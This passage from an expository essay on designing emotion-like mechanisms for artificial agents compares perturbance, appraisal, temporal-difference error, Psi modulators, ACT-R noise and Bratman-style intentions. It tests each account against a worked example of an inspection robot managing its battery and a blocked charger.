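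The account works best for long-lasting emotions. *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* (Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin, 1996) applies it to grief. On this view, attachment to another person is a structure in the mind that generates motives concerning that person, and it continues to do so after the person dies. These motives are highly insistent and overload the mourner's limited capacity to deliberate. The mourner has to dismantle the structure, which takes a long time. Beaudoin and colleagues give a similar account of early romantic love, except that the structure is being built. Theories that limit an emotion to a few hours at most do not easily explain either case.

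A tune stuck in someone's head is a problem for perturbance as a criterion of emotion, because it can be impossible to get rid of even when it is neither important nor urgent. Beaudoin and colleagues raise this example themselves and conclude that there is no sharp line between cognition and emotion. They may be right, but the example still shows that an agent can be in perturbance without having what most people would call an emotion. The criterion also leaves out mild pleasures and passing annoyances that never threaten anyone's control of their thoughts.

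Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996), in *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*, thought the notion of perturbance promising but warned against reducing emotion to disturbed attention. They argued that understanding human emotions also requires understanding the motives involved, and that treating grief mainly as a loss of control could partly distort our view of it. A mourner who has regained control of her thoughts may still be grieving. Having a separate term lets researchers study perturbance without claiming that it covers all of emotion.

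### Appraisal, reward and modulators

Appraisal theories explain emotions by how an agent assesses events. In *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), Ortony, Clore and Collins describe emotions as positive or negative reactions to events, agents' actions, and objects. People judge events by their goals, actions by their standards, and objects by their likes and dislikes. Fear is displeasure at the prospect of an unwanted event, relief is pleasure when such an event does not happen, and anger combines displeasure at an event with disapproval of whoever caused it. A robot could therefore be afraid when it might run out of charge, but it could be angry about a trolley blocking its charger only if it also blamed somebody for leaving it there.

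The psychologist Rainer Reisenzein (2009) proposed a simpler mechanism based on beliefs and desires. One process compares each new belief with the agent's existing beliefs and signals surprise if they conflict. Another compares the new belief with the agent's desires and signals pleasure or displeasure. An agent that wants something is happy when it becomes certain it will get it and unhappy when it becomes certain it won't. While the agent is uncertain, it hopes for what it wants or fears what it doesn't want.

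Appraisal appeals to a designer mainly because it distinguishes fear from anger and relief, which neither importance nor perturbance can do. The robot's planner also already holds most of the beliefs and goals that the comparisons need. But nearly every useful piece of news bears on some desire. If the robot learns that the lift is one floor away rather than two, Reisenzein's comparison produces a little pleasure. Ortony and colleagues deal with such cases by giving each emotion a threshold that the reaction must exceed. This brings back a cut-off, though theirs at least applies to a reaction to an event, whereas the one in ACRES applied to a standing concern. An appraisal can also be correct and have no effect, as when a program writes "unwanted and unexpected" in a log file that nothing reads.

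In reinforcement learning, a designer can derive emotions from numbers that the agent already computes. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, surveyed 52 papers on such agents. Several of the models they cover use the temporal-difference error, the difference between how well things are going and how well the agent expected them to go:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

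Here $V(s)$ is the value of situation $s$ (the total discounted reward the agent expects from then on), $r$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the new situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A positive error counts as joy and a negative one as distress.

Suppose a free charger has a value of 10 and an occupied one a value of 4. The charger is free on four visits out of five, there is no reward on the way, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Once the robot has learned these values, heading for the charger is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4) = 7.92. If the robot finds the charger free, the error is 9 − 7.92 = 1.08, a small joy. If it finds the charger occupied, the error is 3.6 − 7.92 = −4.32, a distress four times as large. Over many visits the errors average out to zero, because the joys are four times as frequent as the distresses.

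The signal is precise, and it requires no extra computation in an agent that learns this way. It also doesn't depend on where the designer puts the zero of the reward scale. Some other models treat negative values as fear. If the designer subtracted one point from every reward, all the robot's values would eventually fall by 10, and under those models it would count as afraid at the occupied charger, where the value would now be −6. The errors would stay the same once the robot had relearned its values.

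But the error appears at every step of learning, so a program learning noughts and crosses would have thousands of joys and sorrows a minute. The error also disappears when nothing new happens. When the robot learns that every charger is blocked, the value of its situation might drop from 4 to 0, for an error of −4. A minute later the chargers are still blocked and the battery is still running down, but the value is still 0, so the error is 0 and the robot's distress is over on this criterion.

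In one early robot in the survey, low energy by itself counted as sadness, which makes the emotion another name for an unmet need. Anger came from hunger in one system, from a lack of progress in others, and from shrinking rewards in another. Some papers didn't describe how numbers were converted into emotions. A few systems only displayed the emotion to people nearby, and it had no effect on learning or choice. Under the functional definition that a designer needs, such a display doesn't make the robot emotional.

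Dörner and Bach identify emotion with a pattern of modulators, such as how aroused the agent is, how finely it perceives and how readily it changes its mind. This account includes what happens to the rest of the system, which appraisal and failure leave out. But modulators always have some setting, so either the agent is in some emotional state whenever it is switched on, or the designer must decide which patterns count as emotions. A robot that dims its sensors every night to save power also changes how it perceives, even though nothing has happened that matters to it.

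### Six verdicts on a low battery

The table applies the criteria to one sequence of events. It assumes that charging is important enough to pass the cut-off and that the robot usually finds the charger free.

| Criterion | Battery is low and the robot goes to charge | The charger is occupied | Every charger is blocked and the robot can attend to nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance above a cut-off | Emotion | Emotion | Emotion |
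| Failure of the routine response | Motive only | Emotion, unless another charger is easy to reach | Emotion |
| Perturbance | Motive only | Motive only, if the robot can still put charging aside | Emotion, if the motive would return when put aside |
| Appraisal | At most a slight fear of running flat | Disappointment, and more fear | Strong fear, then distress once running flat is certain |
| Temporal-difference error | Almost nothing, if the robot expected the drop in charge | Distress | Distress at the news, then nothing until something changes |
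| Pattern of modulators | Emotion only if the settings shift noticeably | Probably a moderate shift | A large shift |

Only the importance criterion classifies the routine trip as an emotion without qualification. That is a good reason to reject the criterion, since it would put the robot in an emotional state several times a day during normal operation. When the robot finds the charger occupied, most of the criteria classify its state as an emotion, but perturbance does not. The robot has had bad news and may need a new plan, but it can still answer a call about a leak if it decides to.

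The verdicts on the blocked chargers nearly agree, but for different reasons. An engineer using the temporal-difference error would have to measure it at the moment the robot learned that the chargers were blocked. An engineer testing for perturbance would have to wait, and would also have to rule out that the robot's exclusive focus on charging was sensible, as it may be with 3 per cent of its battery left.

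The accounts differ again when someone moves a trolley and frees a charger. The robot appraises this as a relief, and its temporal-difference error is large and positive, but no routine has failed and the perturbance should soon end. Moffat and colleagues can explain the relief only by referring to the earlier failure.

A designer can combine these criteria because they describe different parts of an episode. Failure and appraisal concern what starts the episode, modulators concern what it does to the system, and perturbance is one way the agent can lose control of it. The robot needs both an appraisal and a change in its modulators to meet the definition of emotion used so far, in which events that matter to the agent's motives change its processing as a whole. When that change takes a lot of resources, failure of the routine response is a sensible trigger for it, because the robot can then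 make its ordinary trips without changing its modulators.

### Whether intelligence needs emotion

A designer might still ask whether to give the robot emotions at all. The best-known argument that intelligence needs them comes from neurologist Antonio Damasio. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described patients with frontal lobe damage who kept their memory and did well on intelligence tests but could no longer manage their lives. One of them, whom he called Elliot, felt very little emotion. He could list the options in a situation and explain their consequences, yet he made ruinous decisions about work and money. Damasio concluded that emotion helps people decide. In his theory, bodily reactions mark an option as good or bad before the person has reasoned it through.

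Sloman thinks the inference from these patients contains an obvious mistake. The damage impairs both emotion and good judgement, but two abilities can depend on the same mechanism without either depending on the other. If the inspection robot's laser scanner breaks, the robot can no longer map corridors or line itself up with the charger, but this doesn't show that mapping depends on being able to line up with the charger.

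Sloman's objection defeats the argument based on the patients alone, but Damasio's group also had experimental evidence. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) asked people to draw cards from four decks, two of which gave larger wins but lost money in the long run. Healthy participants began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and they started to avoid those decks before they could explain why. Patients with frontal damage didn't show this anticipatory sweating and kept choosing badly, in some cases even after they had worked out which decks were bad. This is better evidence because the bodily reaction comes between the cards and the choice, as it should if the theory is right. Maia and McClelland (2004) weakened this evidence by questioning participants more closely. They found that people who chose well usually already knew which decks were better, so the sweating may have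 accompanied that knowledge rather than guided the choice.

Even if Damasio is right about people, his conclusion may not apply to machines. *Critical Comparison of Architectures Modelling Motivation and Emotions* (Dias, Martinho and colleagues, 2005) quotes his definition of emotion, which combines an evaluation with responses directed mostly at the body. People may use bodily reactions to decide because evolution gave them bodies that react. A robot could instead choose a deck using stored estimates of how much each one pays.

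Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002) make the strongest case against Sloman, on design grounds. In *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, an IBM research report, they reject his view that emotion merely emerges from other mechanisms. They propose a dedicated emotion mechanism that would coordinate the layers of the architecture, allow flexible responses to new situations, help the agent attach meaning to its experiences, and help it acquire goals and act on them. They argue mainly that without such a mechanism, a designer has to specify in advance how the system should respond to every conflict between its processes, and nobody can foresee all of those conflicts in a changing environment.

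They also point to the benefits of good moods, which psychologists have found can improve problem-solving and learning. Accounts that base emotion on alarms and conflicts over resources, or on disrupted attention, don't readily explain this.

Their own design, Joshua Blue, stores what it learns as a network of concepts. Each concept has a valence, a number for how good or bad the associated experience was. The system as a whole also has a valence, which works like a mood, and activation flows more easily to concepts whose valence is close to it. A bad mood would make bad memories easier to recall. A separate arousal level controls how widely activation spreads. The only built-in motives are to avoid pain and seek pleasure, and the system would have to learn the rest from experience.

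This is a reasonable way to build a system that learns what matters, but Alvarado and colleagues describe what they expect Joshua Blue to do and report no experiment comparing it with a version that lacks valence and arousal. They concede that Sloman is right to question whether a system needs emotion if its designer has already specified all its responses. They also accept that their coordinating mechanism could be called something other than emotion and would function the same way. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the ambiguity in the word "emotion" that Sloman complains about. He has disruptive states in mind, while Alvarado and colleagues are defending a constant background evaluation that they believe guides all thought.

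One of their criticisms is mistaken. They take Sloman to hold that emotion has no causal role because it is a by-product, but by-products can have effects, as when a traffic jam delays an ambulance. Beaudoin and colleagues make the same point about perturbance, which nobody designs but which affects whatever controls the agent. Sloman's allies haven't always been clear about this either. In *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, Beaudoin quotes with approval a commentary in which the philosopher Margaret Boden credits the 1996 paper with showing that emotions are essential to any complex intelligent system. Sloman says people wrongly read a very similar claim into his work.

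Experiments could at least show whether emotion helps a particular agent, but a fair comparison is hard to make. In two of the studies discussed in the survey by Moerland and colleagues, agents with emotion-like appraisals received an estimate of their distance from the goal, which the agents without emotions did not get. If the emotional agents do better, the extra information could be the reason. A fair test would give both versions of the robot the same sensors, estimates and computing time, and then block a charger in a way that neither had encountered before. Until someone runs tests like this, designers have good reason to treat emotion as an option that may help rather than as a requirement.

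### Wanting without liking

If an agent can have motives without emotions, it should be possible to find a motive without an emotion in an animal. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues came close to this in rats and mice. They separated "wanting", the pull that makes an animal pursue a reward, from "liking", its immediate reaction of pleasure on getting the reward.

The experimenters measured liking from facial reactions. Rats lick their lips and stick out their tongues when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. Human babies react similarly. The experimenters can run a solution directly into a rat's mouth through a small tube and score the reactions from slow-motion video. The rat doesn't have to seek the food or choose to eat it, so the score doesn't depend on how much the rat wants it.

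Berridge, Venier and Robinson (1989) used this method on rats whose dopamine neurons they had destroyed with a toxin. Many researchers then thought dopamine produced the pleasure of rewards. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but their faces still reacted normally to sweet and bitter tastes. Berridge and Robinson (1998) later found that rats with almost no dopamine left in the relevant areas could also learn to dislike a sweet taste that had been followed by illness. The rats could still evaluate food and update that evaluation, but they did nothing to get food.

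Other experiments went in the opposite direction. Berridge and Valenstein (1991) electrically stimulated part of the hypothalamus in rats, which made them eat eagerly. The stimulation didn't increase their positive reactions to sugar, and if anything they showed more signs of dislike. Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mutant mice with unusually high levels of dopamine. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, these mice left the start sooner than ordinary mice, stopped less often and went more directly to the goal. But when they tasted sugar, their faces showed no more liking than those of ordinary mice.

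Wanting can even appear before the animal has enjoyed the reward. Robinson and Berridge (2013) squirted intensely salty water into rats' mouths whenever a lever appeared, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that created a severe need for salt, a state they had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it, although they had only ever found the salt disgusting.

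These results show that an animal can pursue something without a matching increase in pleasure, and can take pleasure in something without pursuing it. They don't show that the animals had motives without any emotion. Licking the lips is a reaction to a taste, and need not count as an episode that changes the animal's processing as a whole. The mutant mice also resisted distraction better than ordinary mice, and a theorist who identifies emotion with modulators might count that as part of an emotional state. Losing dopamine also impairs movement, which could explain some of the failure to eat in the earliest experiments, but it cannot explain the behavior of the mutant mice, which did more than usual.

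The experiments do count against treating a positive temporal-difference error as happiness, a common shortcut in reinforcement learning. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine signals this error, and some of the models that Moerland and colleagues survey use the shortcut on that basis. But rats with almost no dopamine still react to sugar as if they like it, and mice with extra dopamine don't like it any more than usual. If dopamine does carry the error signal, the signal is a poor measure of pleasure, at least for tastes.

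A designer can use the separation by giving the robot one variable for how strongly a charger attracts it and another for how much the charger helped when the robot used it. For the corroded dock, the attraction would be high and the benefit close to zero, so an engineer could see that the robot keeps returning to a charger that barely helps it.

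## Letting emotion change perception, thinking and action

A robot that finds its charger blocked may need a new plan, and it may also need to plan differently, for example faster and in less detail. The Psi theory identifies emotion with changes of this second kind. It describes them mainly with four modulators: arousal (how ready the agent is to act), the resolution level (how finely it compares things), the selection threshold (how hard it is to distract from its current motive) and the securing rate (how often it checks its surroundings). These modulators affect how the robot uses its motives and its map, but they don't change the motives or the map themselves.

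### What the modulators respond to

Much of the input comes from the needs for certainty and competence. Surprises lower certainty, while failures and unmet needs lower competence. Dörner and colleagues also give each event a larger effect at first than later. If certainty stands at 0.9 and a surprise worth 0.1 arrives, the level drops to 0.7 and then recovers to 0.8. The brief extra drop raises arousal sharply. The agent usually stops what it is doing for a moment and looks around, which an observer would describe as a fright. The lasting drop keeps it more alert than before. A robot built this way would react to the news that its charger is blocked and keep reacting while the charger stayed blocked, whereas the temporal-difference error provides only the first reaction.

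Arousal depends on the number and strength of unmet needs. In people, it comes with tense muscles, a faster heartbeat, deeper breathing and wider pupils. When arousal rises, Psi's simulated steam engine burns more fuel to raise its steam pressure. The inspection robot could keep its motors powered and its processor at full speed so that it could set off at once. This would use more energy, which is a problem when the arousal comes from a low battery.

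The resolution level falls as arousal rises. It controls how exact a match has to be when the agent compares two things in memory. Psi constantly makes such comparisons to recognise places, check whether an action is possible, choose the action whose result looks most like the goal, and decide whether it has arrived. A coarse comparison is quicker, and an agent under pressure may have no time for a fine one. But a coarse comparison also makes different things look the same. The robot might conclude that it has reached the charger when it is only in a similar alcove, or that a door is open when it is only ajar. Its plans become short and rough, and they look more promising than they are because the robot overlooks details that would make them fail.

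In Bach's MicroPsi, the resolution level rises with the strength of the current motive and falls with its urgency. If the robot badly needs to charge, it can plan the trip carefully when it has an hour, but has to take the first route that looks right when it has two minutes. If the resolution level depended on arousal alone, it would be the same in both cases.

The securing rate rises when certainty falls, so the agent turns away from its task more often to look for dangers and opportunities. This is sensible in a place it cannot predict. In MicroPsi, low competence also raises the rate, while a strong and urgent motive lowers it. Checking takes time from everything else. If one look around takes the robot two seconds, checking every twenty seconds uses a tenth of its time, and checking every three seconds uses two thirds. Dörner and colleagues report that at very low certainty, Psi does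 almost nothing but scan for danger.

### What should raise the selection threshold

With a selection threshold of 0.1, the robot stopped mapping when its battery level fell to about 0.30 and resumed at about 0.52. If an emotion raises the threshold to 0.2, charging must reach a strength of 0.732 to interrupt mapping, which happens at a battery level of about 0.19. Its strength must then fall to 0.332 before mapping resumes, at a battery level of about 0.63. Each outing can therefore use 44 per cent of the battery instead of 22. The trip to the charger and back takes 6 per cent, which leaves 38 per cent for mapping instead of 16.

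The robot is now harder to distract, which is both good and bad. A call about a leak, with a strength of 0.7, would have interrupted mapping at the lower threshold, which required 0.632, but it doesn't at the higher one. The robot also has less charge in reserve, because it now starts back with 19 per cent and needs 15 per cent to return from the far end of the building.

A designer has to decide which conditions should raise the threshold. In Psi, it rises with arousal, which depends on all the agent's unmet needs together. This can go badly wrong because the threshold protects whichever motive is in control. Suppose the robot is mapping and its threshold is a multiple of its battery shortfall, so the threshold rises as the battery empties. If the multiple is 0.2, charging takes over at a battery level of about 0.24. If it is 0.3, charging takes over at about 0.11, which is too late to return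 from the far end. If it is 0.4, the robot never goes to charge, because the threshold rises too fast for the charging motive to overcome it.

MicroPsi ties the threshold to the strength and urgency of the motive in control, so a low battery makes the robot harder to divert only once it is heading for the charger. Low general competence reduces the threshold, which also makes sense because a robot that keeps failing should be easier to draw away from what it is doing. This rule suits the inspection robot better than Psi's, though the designer would still have to cap the threshold below the level at which the robot gets stranded.

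### From settings to fear and anger

The same few modulators can produce many different states. Bach describes particular emotions as combinations of modulator settings and what has happened to the agent's motives. The table gives four of his descriptions, each with an invented example for the robot.

| Emotion | What has happened | How the agent's processing changes | The robot's case |
|---|---|---|---|
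| Fear | The agent expects something bad | Higher arousal | It may run flat on the way to the charger |
| Anxiety | The agent is uncertain and its competence is low | Higher arousal, frequent checks of the surroundings | It has lost its position, and its last three routes failed |
| Anger | An obstacle, usually another agent, has kept it from an important goal | Higher arousal, coarser resolution, a higher selection threshold, more readiness to act, and a new aim of punishing the obstacle | Someone has left a trolley in front of the charger |
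| Sadness | Every way to the goal that it can think of has failed, and there is no obstacle to act against | Lower arousal, less readiness to act, a search for support | A power cut has disabled all the chargers |

Bach separates joy from bliss by arousal alone. Both come with a large reward, but arousal is high in joy and low in bliss.

Anger might develop like this. Suppose the robot reaches the charger and finds the trolley blocking it. It expected a free charger, so its certainty drops and its arousal jumps. It nudges the trolley, which doesn't move, so its competence drops too and its arousal rises further. The resolution level falls, so the robot's planner considers fewer options and treats the trolley like the light bin it pushed aside last week. Its selection threshold rises, and it ignores a call from the second floor.

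The robot's next action depends on how much competence it has left. Dörner and colleagues describe a similar case in which an obstacle blocks Psi's way to water. With moderate competence, Psi attacks the obstacle, partly to learn about it and partly to have some effect on something. The attack is rather blind because resolution is low. With little competence, Psi flees or approaches hesitantly and watches. With very high competence, its arousal stays lower and it examines the obstacle calmly. The robot might therefore ram the trolley, back away from it, or look underneath and find the brake. The same mechanism produces all these responses at different levels of competence, so the designer doesn't have to write a separate rule for each.

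Competence can also fall when nothing goes wrong. Once Psi has learned reliable routes to food and water, it satisfies its needs before they become strong, so each success restores only a little competence. Its competence slowly falls until it leaves its usual route and explores, as a bored person might. The detour sometimes harms Psi, but it may find another source of water before the first one dries up.

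### Arousal as noise in memory

*Emotion in Cognitive Architecture* (Morita, 2022) describes a different approach, in which models represent arousal as noise in memory. These models use ACT-R, a cognitive architecture that psychologists have used for decades to model human memory and skill. Each memory in ACT-R has a level of activation, and ACT-R retrieves the most active one. Noise adds a random amount to every level, so ACT-R sometimes retrieves a weaker memory instead.

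Suppose the robot's memory of the north charger has an activation of 1.2 and its memory of the east charger has 0.9. With no noise, it always recalls the north charger. Under ACT-R's usual formula, it recalls the north charger about 89 per cent of the time with a noise setting of 0.1, and about 60 per cent with a setting of 0.5. The extra noise is unhelpful when the north charger is free, but it helps the robot recall the alternative when a trolley blocks the north one. Low resolution in Psi makes the robot confuse the two chargers rather than recall them in a less predictable order.

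When Morita and his colleagues changed the noise, their models recalled different memories and switched between task goals differently. They treat pleasantness separately, as reward. In one of their models, the reward comes from discovering patterns. As the model turns these patterns into fixed rules, it has fewer left to discover, and its motivation fades until something new turns up. Psi, by contrast, responds to routine by exploring.

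Morita's interactive systems adjust noise and rewards in response to a user's heart rate and similar signals, to guide the user towards a better state. In one experiment, a web advertising system with an ACT-R memory model reduced people's repetitive thinking when the model worked against their current tendency. This may be a good use of the architecture, but it doesn't give the system its own emotion in the functional sense, because the user's heartbeat sets the noise, not the system's motives. To give the inspection robot this kind of arousal, a designer would have to connect the noise to the robot's own needs.

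### People and simulated agents on an island

Dörner's group tested Psi with a computer game that people and simulated agents could both play. *„Insel“*, Detje's German guide to the game, describes an island with 45 places and 150 connections between them. The player controls James, a version of Psi's steam engine with the same needs for water and oil, and collects nuggets of an imaginary nuclear fuel. Rough paths, sulphurous gas and falling rocks can damage James. Players have to discover which of his tools work on which objects, and they never see a map. People earned 20 pfennigs for each nugget and lost five nuggets for each James they ruined.

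Dörner and Starker, in *Should successful agents have Emotions?*, compared 20 people who played for two hours with 20 Psi agents that played for an equivalent time. The agents had different "personalities", meaning different settings such as how fast arousal rises with a need. The researchers counted eight kinds of event, including moves, breakdowns and nuggets found. They reported a canonical correlation of 0.88 between the people and the agents and concluded that the two groups behaved similarly.

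That number is weaker evidence than it looks. A canonical correlation uses the weighted combinations of two sets of measures that agree best. With eight measures on each side and only 20 pairs, it can be high even when the data are unrelated. Each person must also be paired with an agent, and Dörner and Starker don't explain how they made the pairs. Even a real match wouldn't show that people and Psi played in similar ways for the same reasons. People already know that puddles contain water and that hazelnuts are oily, whereas Psi starts with no such knowledge. People also read James's thirst from a gauge, while Psi's thirst directly affects its processing.

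Dörner and Starker's other comparison tests modulation more directly. They ran the same 20 agents again with arousal and resolution fixed at a medium level. The table shows how the agents with working modulation differed from those with fixed settings. The *t* value is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error, so values far from zero are unlikely to be due to chance.

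| Measure | Agents with working modulation | *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Successful moves | More | 2.92 |
| Unsuccessful moves | No reliable difference | 1.34 |
| Places visited | Fewer | −3.05 |
| Breakdowns | Fewer | −7.96 |
| Approaches to objects | No reliable difference | 1.76 |
| Successful uses of tools on objects | More | 20.33 |
| Unsuccessful uses of tools on objects | Fewer | −2.71 |
| Nuggets collected | More | 14.62 |

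The agents with modulation were clearly better at the game. They broke down less and found more nuggets, although they saw less of the island. An earlier study by Katrin Hille, using a forerunner of Psi, also found that emotional systems generally did better.

The size of the effect is a reason for caution, however. With 20 agents in each group, a *t* of 14.62 means the averages differed by more than four and a half standard deviations. A gap that large suggests that the agents with fixed settings had some basic problem. The researchers had built Psi to work with varying arousal, and a medium setting may have been a bad one. They don't report trying other fixed values. Since the selection threshold in Psi depends on arousal, fixing arousal may have fixed the threshold as well, so we can't tell from this result which modulator mattered.

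Two more versions of the agent would help to separate these explanations. One would use the best fixed settings the researchers could find. The other would replay the changing settings from a different agent's game, so that arousal and resolution still rose and fell but were unrelated to what was happening. If the normal agents beat both, the benefit would have to come from matching the settings to the situation. If they beat only the medium settings, Dörner and Starker would have shown only that medium was a poor choice of fixed settings.

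These simulations are more than twenty years old, and much of the field has moved on to other questions. Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 298 publications in *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence*. About 32 per cent dealt mainly with recognising people's emotions and 30 per cent with expressing emotion in text, speech or faces. Another 25 per cent dealt with what the review calls affective cognition, which includes working out which emotion a situation calls for and letting that emotion influence learning and decisions. Borotschnig's 2025 proposal belongs with this last group, but it changes only which policy the agent selects, not how finely the agent perceives.

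### Low-power mode and the trolley

Critics can object that if emotion is a pattern of settings, any device that adjusts itself has emotions. The robot that dims its sensors every night is easy to exclude, but a phone in low-power mode is harder. When its battery runs low, the phone dims its screen, slows its processor and fetches mail less often, so several settings change together to meet something like a need.

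One reply is that the phone responds only to its battery level, while Psi's settings also respond to events, which the agent registers as surprises, failures or successes in relation to what it was trying to do. This excludes the phone and fits the definition of emotion used so far, which requires an event that matters to the agent. Bach could reply more permissively, since he uses "affect" for any configuration of a cognitive system and keeps "emotion" for something more specific. On that usage, an agent is always in some affective state but only sometimes has an emotion. The stricter reply suits a designer better because it can be tested by checking whether a surprise changes the settings when the battery level stays the same.

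A more serious objection is that modulator settings leave out what anger is about. Someone running for a train and someone furious with a housemate may both have high arousal, narrow attention and no patience for detail. If their modulator settings match, those settings cannot be what makes only one of them angry. The objection succeeds against Dörner and Starker, who write that rising arousal, coarser resolution and hasty action after a sudden loss of competence could be described as anger. The runner could fit that description after dropping her ticket, without being angry.

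Bach treats anger as a directed emotion, which arises when the agent links a need to an object or situation. The robot's anger would consist of the settings together with the blocked motive to charge, the trolley as the obstacle, and a new aim of acting against the trolley. An engineer could test for the new aim by freeing another charger nearby. A robot that only wanted to charge would leave the trolley alone and go to the free charger. If it kept ramming the trolley, acting against the trolley would have become a separate aim. A designer will probably not want this aim in a robot that works in a building full of people, and can leave it out while keeping the changes in arousal and attention.

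Some emotions require a model of the self as well as an object. Dörner and colleagues say that Psi cannot grieve in the full sense, or feel love, jealousy or pride, because it cannot observe itself. To grieve, it would have to recognise that something had satisfied many of its needs and never would again. Bach's architecture adds a model of the self, and he describes pride as high competence combined with living up to one's own standards. Modulators can help explain how such emotions affect an agent's thinking, but the agent needs the self-model to represent what they are about.

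### When modulation makes things worse

Dörner and colleagues introduce Psi with a story that shows how a change in the settings can lead to further change in the same direction. Psi is thirsty and vaguely remembers a place with water, but it cannot recall the way. It starts trying things almost at random, thinks less, and gets hurt by falling rocks at a place it had already learned to avoid. The injury adds another need, which raises arousal further. Lower resolution then leads to worse plans, and each failed plan reduces competence again.

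Whether this loop keeps escalating depends partly on how much each failure lowers the agent's competence. Dörner and colleagues treat the size of this drop as a trait that differs between agents. A Psi whose competence drops a lot after each failure soon gives up, while one whose competence drops little and rises a lot with success keeps trying. Low competence also makes Psi hesitate and plan for longer, which counteracts the haste caused by arousal. A designer can add a more dependable safeguard by setting a minimum resolution level, so that even a highly aroused robot still checks its route for hazards such as rocks or the top of a staircase.

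Withdrawal can also keep a problem going. When part of the world has proved unpredictable, Psi may stop looking at it, which prevents further surprises but also the learning that would have made that part predictable. If a fire door has surprised the robot several times, the robot might stop using the whole corridor and never discover that the caretaker now leaves the door open all day.

Narrow attention is also a poor response to some emergencies. It helps when the robot knows what to do and has to do it quickly, such as reversing away from a falling shelf. When the fire door blocks its usual route, the robot needs to consider more routes than usual, but low resolution makes it consider fewer. A high selection threshold might also make it ignore a caller who could open the door. The designer could let resolution fall only when the robot has a familiar response that still works, or have the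 robot compare the time it needs for planning with the time available. A robot with twenty minutes of charge left has time for two minutes of careful search, even if its arousal is high.

Settings can also outlast their cause. In MicroPsi, each modulator gradually returns to a baseline at a rate the designer chooses. Suppose the trolley has raised the robot's threshold from 0.1 to 0.2, and the extra 0.1 halves every ten minutes once the trolley has gone. The robot charges, returns to mapping and receives a call with a strength of 0.66. A call that strong would normally interrupt mapping, but the robot will ignore such calls until about eighteen minutes after someone moved the trolley. Its state is then closer to a mood than to an emotion, because it affects how the robot responds to events unrelated to the trolley.

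A faster return would shorten this period, but the robot would keep switching between two ways of working if people kept moving trolleys in and out of its way. The designer could instead reset the threshold as soon as the robot is docked and drawing current, and use the gradual return only when the robot cannot tell whether the trouble is over.

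## Turning a chosen motive into an intention

Forming an intention lets the inspection robot charge its battery to 90 per cent, which it could not do with any single selection threshold. When the robot selects the motive to charge, it records a decision to charge to 90 per cent and acts on that record instead of comparing its motives again every few seconds.

A motive that wins the comparison is only the strongest at that moment. To turn it into an intention, a designer has to specify how the recorded decision affects the robot's later planning and when the robot may drop it. The best-known formal work on both questions builds on Bratman's account of intention in people.

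### Bratman's three roles

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future, such as his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, when they could wait and decide at the time. One reason is that deliberation takes time, and there may be little of it at the moment of action. The other is that people need to coordinate with each other and with their own later activities. Bratman's spouse can plan to meet him off the plane only if he has settled on a flight.

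Such an intention is usually part of an incomplete plan, so the agent still has to find a means of carrying it out. Bratman has decided to fly on Sunday, for example, but the plan will fail unless he works out in time how to get from the hotel to the airport.

An intention also rules out incompatible options. The afternoon limousine would get Bratman to the airport, but he is already planning to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he does not consider it. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting. He weighs speed and convenience against cost only when choosing between these two.

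*Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) aims to capture three roles that Bratman gives to intentions. An intention gives the agent a problem to solve, rules out conflicting options, and leads the agent to track whether its attempts succeed. If an attempt fails and the agent still thinks success is possible, it is disposed to try again.

The robot's intention to charge to 0.9 can play all three roles. The robot has to choose a dock and a route. Until it finishes charging, it doesn't consider inspections that would take it off the dock. If it has chosen the corroded dock, it notices that the battery level isn't rising and looks for another dock.

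Ruling out options also saves a lot of work. Bratman, Israel and Pollack argue in *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning* (1988) that a major role of an agent's plans is to limit how much further reasoning it must do. If the robot's planner takes twenty seconds to assess a call, the robot can save most of that time by first checking whether the call would require it to be somewhere else before three o'clock.

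### Staying on the charger

The table compares two robots that are already charging. One has a selection threshold of 0.1 and no intention, while the other intends to charge to 0.9. The strength of mapping is 0.532 throughout, as before.

| Battery level | Strength of charging | How far mapping is ahead | Threshold only | Intention to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.585 | −0.053 | Charge | Charge |
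| 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.037 | Charge | Charge |
| 0.55 | 0.405 | 0.127 | Map | Charge |
| 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.307 | Map | Charge |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.442 | Map | Map |

The intention keeps the robot charging until the battery reaches the level it decided on, even after charging stops being the stronger motive. If the robot then maps until its battery is down to 0.30, it can use 54 per cent of the battery for mapping on each outing instead of 16 per cent, after allowing for the trip to the charger and back.

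A designer could get a similar result by using a larger margin for leaving the charger than for going to it. With a margin of 0.442 for leaving, the robot would stay until the battery reached 0.9 if mapping were the only rival. But a call of strength 0.7 would make it leave once the battery passed about 0.71. The margin makes every rival less likely to win, but the robot still compares them all, so when it stops charging depends on which calls come in.

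This matters when someone is waiting. Suppose the battery gains 1 per cent a minute and the robot starts charging at 2:00 with 30 per cent. A member of staff then asks it to look at a blocked vent. If the robot intends to charge to 90 per cent and then go to the vent, it can tell the caller to expect it at about 3:05. The robot with only a threshold cannot reliably give an arrival time. It will probably leave the charger at about 2:22, but whether it then goes to the vent depends on how strong its motives are at that point, including any from later calls.

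An intention can also give the vent request a turn, which it never got under the selection rule. The designer could let the robot adopt a weaker motive as an intention when its other plans leave a gap, or reserve an hour each afternoon for routine requests. Once the robot has decided to handle the vent request at five past three, it no longer compares that request with mapping.

The vent also shows that an agent can intend to do something it isn't doing yet. A selection threshold protects only the motive currently in control, so it cannot keep a slot free for later.

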